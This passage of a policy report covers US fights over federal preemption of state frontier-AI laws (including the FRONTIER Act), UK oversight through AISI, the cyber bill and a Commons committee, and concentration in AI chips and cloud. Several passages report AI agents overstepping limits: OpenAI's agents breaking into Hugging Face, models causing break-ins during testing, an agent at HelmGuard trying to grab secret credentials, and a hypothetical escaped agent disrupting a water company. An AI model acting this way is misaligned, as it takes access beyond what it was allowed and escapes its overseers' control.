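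On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under the doctrine of implied preemption, courts can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one even if Congress never mentioned preemption. But courts decide whether there is a conflict, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year was a statute.

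### The Great American AI Act draft

The most serious attempt at a statute came from the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Unlike the Cruz moratorium, it would set federal safety rules in place of the state laws it displaced.

The draft would have required frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a statutory basis and $100 million a year for three years.

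In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still have regulated how people use or deploy a model. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them. The federal safety duties would also have expired after three years, along with the ban on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

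Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

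### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills and introduced the part on frontier safety on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
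|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
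| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether that framework and the company's precautions are good enough. The test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That test could be permissive. If a verifier simply multiplied likelihood by size, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster would count as $1 billion of harm, and a very popular model might well produce more benefit than that.

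A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. SB 53 gives no California official comparable control over what frameworks contain. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time and see the unredacted reports. To keep auditors independent, the bill forbids a company and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids the company from tying the auditor's fee to the result. A licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster caused by a model it had assessed. This immunity might persuade firms to take on the work, but it would also remove one reason to do it carefully.

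If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

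Section 8, which contains this power, would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, as it arguably did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Unlike export controls, Section 8 would also cover a dangerous model that a company kept for its own American staff.

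On paper, the bill would give the federal government all five powers. One weakness is that the under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model.

As introduced, the preemption in Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the section targets, which suggests that the word "new" would not spare laws already in force. States could still regulate people and companies that use AI, protect children and apply general laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive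 the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

### The case for one standard

Supporters of preemption mostly cite cost and competition with China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

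Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that preemption was not a goal in itself: "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of conflicting rules. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do so. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that small businesses would pull out of states where compliance cost too much.

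His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier laws. California and New York duplicate some paperwork, but a company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal scheme, if one exists. The heaviest duties in both states fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford lawyers in more than one state.

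In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and very few of those dealt with the training of frontier models. Because his estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, it gives little idea of how much overriding SB 53 and its counterparts would save.

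Trahan's office said that standards for transparency, audits and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", an argument that does not depend on cost. A disaster caused by a frontier model would not stop at a state border, and the federal government employs most of the people with secret knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### The case for state action

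Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. Fiefia told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can try different rules and Congress can copy the ones that work. The federal bills are some evidence for this, since the FRONTIER Act uses SB 53's compute threshold and many of the same duties.

A second argument concerns how fast AI is changing. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling" while the technology was still changing fast. Fiefia said of a three-year ban, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The official summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no expiry date for its narrower preemption.

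State legislators also fear how courts would interpret the draft's three-year ban. In June, 203 of them from 42 states opposed it, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Developing a model is hard to distinguish from using it. If a state required chatbots to stop encouraging self-harm in children, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

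Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI companies could not comply with existing laws. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts in the ordinary way. Fiefia favours a larger federal role than his own bill suggests. He told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Catastrophic risk is the main subject of SB 53, and Fiefia still plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah's next session.

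Some people on both sides accept that federal rules would address catastrophic risk better than state laws. They disagree about what should happen to state laws until federal rules exist, and about whether states should be able to go further after that.

### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced section 9 with floor preemption, under which the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but not those that protect them more. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she was also considering wider incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

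A federal floor would meet Carson's objection to a ceiling but give Schruers much less of the uniformity he wants. It would also leave courts with an awkward comparison between state and federal law. If a state required an audit every three months but gave companies 15 days to report an incident, its audit rule would be stricter than the federal one and its reporting rule looser. A judge might compare the laws clause by clause, keeping the audits and striking down the deadline, or might decide which law was more protective as a whole. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was not known how it would handle such cases.

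On the same day, three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, outlined a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Their bill would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

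The midterm elections on 3 November made a federal minimum standard more likely than one that overrides stricter state laws. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if they were united. Trump could then veto the bill. Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. On the December panel, Butler did not expect Trump to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

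H.R. 9925 had not reached the House floor by the start of December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

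## United Kingdom oversight since 2023

### The 2023 white paper

By December 2026 Parliament had not passed a law on frontier models, and the United Kingdom has no state legislatures to act in its place. The government set out its approach on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A white paper is a statement of policy and has no legal force. In this one, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields:

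- safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably, and those responsible for it should keep checking it for risks
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when an organisation is using AI and have some account of how it reaches decisions
- fairness: AI should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights
- accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for the system
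- contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision

Ministers left the principles out of statute because they thought a new law might hold back innovation and soon go out of date. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period.

Under this approach, the medicines regulator oversees a diagnostic tool built on a model, and the financial regulators oversee a bank that uses the same model to assess loans. These regulators rely on powers Parliament gave them for other purposes, and the white paper added none. As in the United States, this left no regulator responsible for a model's general abilities.

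The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, comes closest to supervising developers, because they train models on large amounts of personal data. It can demand information from a company, fine it and order it to stop misusing the data. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026, the ICO said it was "monitoring developments closely", according to ITPro's *Reports*. It could take action against either company if an agent had taken personal data, but damage to a water company's control system would fall outside its remit if the agent had not accessed any personal data.

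Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a single AI regulator in a private member's bill, but the government kept its sectoral approach, according to a note on Mondaq. Ministers accepted that this approach might not be enough for the most capable models. In their February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, they wrote that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once people understood the risks better.

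### The AI Security Institute

Sunak's government dealt with frontier models through a new research body, the AI Safety Institute. He launched it in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and it grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier that year. Its job was to test advanced models before and after release, study their risks and advise ministers. The institute was part of a government department. No statute created it or gave it powers, and it depended on companies for access to their models.

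In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse images, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US institute changed its name and emphasis in a similar way four months later. Kyle's announcement did not change AISI's legal status.

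AISI has used voluntary access to test models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain's access to unreleased frontier models was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same. AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists, so it can check developers' claims itself. But if its staff found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, they could only try to persuade the company or warn ministers, who had no specific power to stop the release.

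### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim that month in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for a session of Parliament, but did not list a bill to achieve it. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make AISI independent of ministers. More than two years after the election, the government had not introduced such a bill.

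In August 2026 Narayan said that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if regulation seemed the best way to protect the public, and that ministers should not obsess over the mechanism. At Labour's conference that autumn he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argued that the country did not have enough data centres or energy to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

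The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train a model in Britain on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other material without permission, the owners can sue it, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law therefore makes training more expensive but does not help the government determine whether the finished model is dangerous. It also does nothing about models that companies train elsewhere and sell in Britain.

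Some MPs wanted a law banning superintelligence. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. The bill would prohibit developing or operating such a system and have the authorities monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that could be used to build one. The definition depends on what a system can do to a government, so officials might struggle to apply it before someone had built the system. The proposal is also a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

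### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The government chose to address AI incidents through a cyber security bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require providers of essential services, such as energy, water and health care, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. Twelve regulators enforce those rules in their own sectors, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. Ministers introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons first passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

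The bill would extend the rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. An affected organisation would have to send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that the duty would cover significant security breaches even if the service kept running. The attacked organisation makes these reports, so a hospital would report that an AI agent had entered its systems, but the company that built the agent would not have to report merely for having built it.

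Several MPs and peers tried to expand the bill. In the spring of 2026 Sobel proposed an emergency power to shut down AI systems, or the data centres running them, if they posed a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not endorse it.

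Peers returned to the subject when a Lords committee examined the bill in early September, after the attack on Hugging Face. Their amendments differed a good deal in scope:

- Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates. The amendment papers published by UK Parliament explain that she wanted to find out whether the existing definition already covered language models and AI agents.
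- Lord Tarassenko wanted to give AISI powers in statute.
- Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, which he called a "vital safety net", as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported.
- Lord Birt wanted one Office for Cyber Resilience in place of many sector regulators, with a remit wide enough to recommend new sectors for regulation.

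Ministers rejected these wider changes but were already considering a narrower measure. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October Narayan told the Commons that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services. In a speech the same day, he said this would include identifying and reporting near misses as well as serious incidents.

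Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that ministers were still considering these measures, with "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also feared that any reporting duty might fall only on the essential services that suffered an attack, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its new clause. Two commentators have described it very differently. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refused. Miller wrote in *Cyber security*, after the Commons debate a month later, that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or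 control" of an AI agent causes an incident. He called the bill as a whole "a good start" but said it was "barely scratching the surface" of the problem.

Miller's account is closer to the government's stated purpose. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarised that purpose as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. The words he quotes also describe an event that has already occurred. On that reading, the government could investigate after an agent had caused an incident, but could not use the clause to demand access to every new model before release.

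Smith warns that if an energy company or a data centre relies on a model, a regulator could use the clause to treat the model's developer, wherever it is based, as a "critical supplier" to an essential service and bring it within the bill. The same could happen to the developer of an open-weight model if someone had built the energy company's software on it. This is a plausible way for the bill to reach OpenAI or Google, but only if a British essential service uses their models. Much also depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers write under an act, which the government said would follow after it had consulted industry. Those rules could make the clause more demanding than Miller expects without giving ministers as much power as Smith fears.

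The trigger would most naturally apply if an agent under test at an American developer escaped and disrupted a British water company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The developer would clearly have lost control of the agent. If criminals instead directed a model to attack the water company, the company would have to report the attack under the ordinary rules, but it is hard to call that a loss of control because the model would be doing what its operators wanted.

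The clause's wording is open to dispute even when nobody directed the agent to do harm. Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". A business that never monitored its agents might claim that it had lost nothing, although a court could answer that it had still lost control. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, which suggests that the government had not settled the clause's scope.

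Another weakness of the bill is that companies could decide whether to disclose near misses, which can show regulators a problem before it causes damage. At HelmGuard, the security company where Miller is chief technology officer, an AI agent tried to fetch secret credentials from live systems before the company's defences stopped it. Because the attempt did no harm, the bill would not have required HelmGuard to tell anyone. HelmGuard has a commercial interest in closer monitoring of agents, but Miller's example shows a gap between the bill and Narayan's speech of 12 October.

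The Lords added the clause to the bill, and the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the text before it can become law, and the further rules on AI would come after that.

### Models built abroad

Most developers of frontier models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Google DeepMind is in London but belongs to an American company. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs that examines policy in those areas, described the foreign firms as beyond "the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is true for some regulatory actions but not for others.

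Parliament can set conditions for selling a service in Britain, wherever the seller is based, just as California regulates any developer that offers a model to Californians. It could require developers to give AISI access to a model before offering it to British customers, and fine those that refused or block their services. Controlling how a company trains a model abroad is much harder. Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI for allegedly copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped that part of its case. A British regulator would struggle to inspect a data centre in Texas or stop a training run there without help from the American authorities.

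A regulator cannot recall an open-weight model once British companies have copies on their own machines. It can fine the original developer, if the developer is within its reach, but to stop the model being used it would have to act against the British users. The committee expects these models, which Chinese companies in particular release, to spread widely through the economy because they are cheap.

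Decisions in Washington can also restrict AISI's access. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Infosecurity Magazine used stronger terms, reporting that the Trump administration had blocked access for any testing body outside the United States. A company can lawfully refuse a request but not an order with legal force. The companies had good reason to comply with either, because three months earlier the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to suspend two models.

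By 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said the government had worked with the White House "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. British ministers had to negotiate with a foreign government for access that companies had already agreed to give. A British law requiring access might not have prevented the interruption, since a developer could have faced conflicting demands from two governments. But it would at least have given the developer a reason to resist the American request and allowed ministers to delay the model's sale in Britain.

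That option has drawbacks because British businesses, as Smith stresses, depend on American and Chinese models, including for finding flaws in their own software. Some developers also already release models later in Britain than in the United States. But the June suspension, when British customers lost Fable 5 because of an American letter, showed that this dependence is also a danger. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, which would gain from a move to domestic suppliers, argues that reliance on foreign suppliers gives them and their governments "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. Narayan said on 12 October that if the British state cannot control the technologies on which the country depends, "neither can the people that it represents".

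### The committee's ten gaps

The committee's report, published on 18 November 2026, was the most detailed official case yet for replacing voluntary oversight with law. Its Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members praised AISI's expertise but noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

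The MPs identified ten gaps. The table groups eight of them under the five powers and shows the position in early December and the likely effect of the cyber bill on frontier developers.

| Power | The committee's gaps | Position in December 2026 | If the cyber bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that it exists | None directly | No duty to announce a training run or a model | No change |
| Examine it | II. Statutory access to models; III. Independent verification of safety claims | AISI tests by consent; the ICO can demand information about personal data | Government can gather information after an agent causes an incident through loss of control |
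| Set a standard | I. Definitions of harm and acceptable risk; IV. Controls on training, internal use and containment; V. Safety evidence before release; VIII. Safeguards for irreversible release | No binding standard for frontier models | Possible security duties for a developer that counts as a critical supplier |
| Be told of incidents | VI. Compulsory incident reports | No general duty on developers; breaches of personal data go to the ICO | Essential services and their IT providers report; developers do so only if they fall into a regulated group |
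| Stop or penalise | VII. Power to restrict or halt | Fines and orders under general law | Penalties for breaking the bill's duties |

The gaps in standards mostly concern the period before release, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after that. Internal use also matters because agents caused several of the 2026 break-ins during testing, before the public could buy them.

Two of the ten gaps do not fit the five powers. Gap IX concerns liability and redress for people who suffer harm, and Gap X concerns protection for whistleblowers. Former employees described commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and the risk of losing money if they raised concerns. Better protection would help a regulator learn about incidents a company had concealed, but it would not replace a duty on the company to report them.

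None of the gaps on the committee's list is specifically about how a regulator would learn that a model exists. But a regulator can hardly halt a dangerous training run unless someone tells it that the run has started. Any statute based on the list would probably need a duty to notify, like the one President Biden's order imposed for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or compulsory registration of large developers, as in the American FRONTIER Act.

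The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, an association for people who work in technology law, the regulator could:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit a release
- suspend a service if nobody could control its risks

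Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. A significant change in a model's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. The FRONTIER Act would also let a government suspend a model's development or release, but only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The committee would require all developers of high-risk systems to produce safety evidence before release.

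Giving statutory powers to AISI itself, as Lord Tarassenko favours, would avoid building a second organisation that needs many of the same scarce experts. If AISI and the regulator are separate, as the committee favours, developers may speak more openly to AISI's scientists, who cannot fine them, and the scientists are freer to criticise the regulator's decisions. But this arrangement works only if AISI can pass what it learns to the regulator, and developers may be less open because they know it can.

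The MPs did not think domestic regulation would be enough. They also recommended a general duty on developers to prevent harm, legal rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months but does not have to accept the recommendations.

### The Prime Minister's commitments

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, answered questions from the chairs of the Commons committees on 30 November. Days earlier, attackers had struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that they had used AI tools, although the investigation was unfinished. He also read from a letter in which AISI's officials said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. The officials were "highly uncertain"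 but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a review of cyber defences across government. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The attack had exposed a limit of that bill, which did not cover government services such as benefit payments. Ministers will table an amendment committing them to review whether to include such services, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government also pointed to another £500 million in the October Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

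His main proposal was international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety around four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
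- AI serves the public, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third guardrails correspond to gaps the Commons committee had identified two weeks earlier. Burnham asked companies to follow the same approach voluntarily in the meantime and offered AISI's help with independent tests. Downing Street's list of commitments did not include a bill to give a British regulator powers over frontier developers.

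AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) puts the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after Burnham spoke. Any agreement the leaders reach there will legally bind developers only where governments write it into their own law.

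## How concentrated chips, cloud computing, data and models are

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. In AI, it varies by stage of production. For example, Nvidia has only one rival of comparable size in chips, while several developers have each had the best model at some point.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated when they review mergers.

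Cloud computing in Britain is a useful example. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, published its final decision on the sector on 31 July 2025, as the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* records. It estimated that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, each had 30% to 40% of the market, and Google had 5% to 10%, according to Euronews (2025). The lowest and highest figures give:

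30² + 30² + 5² = 900 + 900 + 25 = 1,825

40² + 40² + 10² = 1,600 + 1,600 + 100 = 3,300

Microsoft and Amazon alone contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points. Even at the bottom of that range, Google's small share takes the total past 1,800. The remaining providers barely change the total, since ten firms with 1% each would add only 10 points.

The world market looks less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's estimates for July to September 2026: 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google. Including the smaller firms on Synergy's list, the squared shares add up to about 1,360 points. The difference is partly because the world figures include Chinese providers such as Alibaba, which a British hospital or bank may not consider a realistic alternative. Neither calculation is specific to AI services, which make up about a third of cloud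 spending worldwide, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

### Nvidia's position in chips

Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google supplied 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1% and China's Huawei 3.2%. These figures are rough, since most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's figures are the most reliable because the company discloses the most, and Amazon's are the least reliable.

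These shares understate how much an ordinary buyer depends on Nvidia. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres, where other companies can rent them. Without those two, Nvidia's share is about 90% (62.5 out of 69.8). The New York Times also estimates that Nvidia makes about 90% of the chips in big AI projects. However, Google now sells some chips to other data-centre operators, so buyers are gaining another option.

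Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company as a whole was very profitable, with direct production costs taking only about a quarter of revenue. AMD's data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the three months to September.

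Such margins give customers a strong reason to seek alternatives, and Nvidia's largest customers can afford to. Four or five of them accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon buy enough chips to justify the cost of designing their own.

To compete, a chipmaker needs manufacturing capacity and memory as well as a good design. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep the processor working, and Nvidia gets most of its supply from the South Korean company SK Hynix. By late October Nvidia had committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and most of the latest increase was for memory. Smaller chipmakers have to compete for the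 remaining supplies and capacity.

Software is another barrier, because developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA platform and have to adapt them to run on another company's hardware. Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, considers this work slow and costly. But one AI developer told JPMorgan that getting a model to run on AMD chips now took three days, down from six to 12 months a year earlier, with AI models doing much of the engineering, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. This is one company's experience, but if others can do the same, CUDA will protect Nvidia much less than it used to.

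Forecasts show Nvidia's share falling. JPMorgan puts its share of leading developers' agreements for future computing at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Nvidia to supply 33.1% of AI accelerators in 2027, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). That forecast counts chips of every size equally, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch's figures for computing power.

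DIGITIMES expects Google to sell or use more than 8 million of the 26 million chips in its forecast, and Amazon more than 3 million. A DIGITIMES analyst explained that Google orders enough to reserve manufacturing capacity in Taiwan. If the forecast is right, Nvidia will face stronger competition, but mostly from companies that already dominate cloud computing.

### Cloud lock-in and ownership of compute

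Leaving a cloud service is expensive once a company has built its software on it. The software may rely on the provider's databases and security tools, so engineers have to rewrite parts of it. The old provider may also charge an egress fee for moving data out. Fewer than 1% of British customers switch each year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. This figure alone does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also found that high fees, incompatible systems and a lack of skills made switching harder. Amazon called the CMA's proposed action "unwarranted" and pointed to its investment in British businesses, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*.

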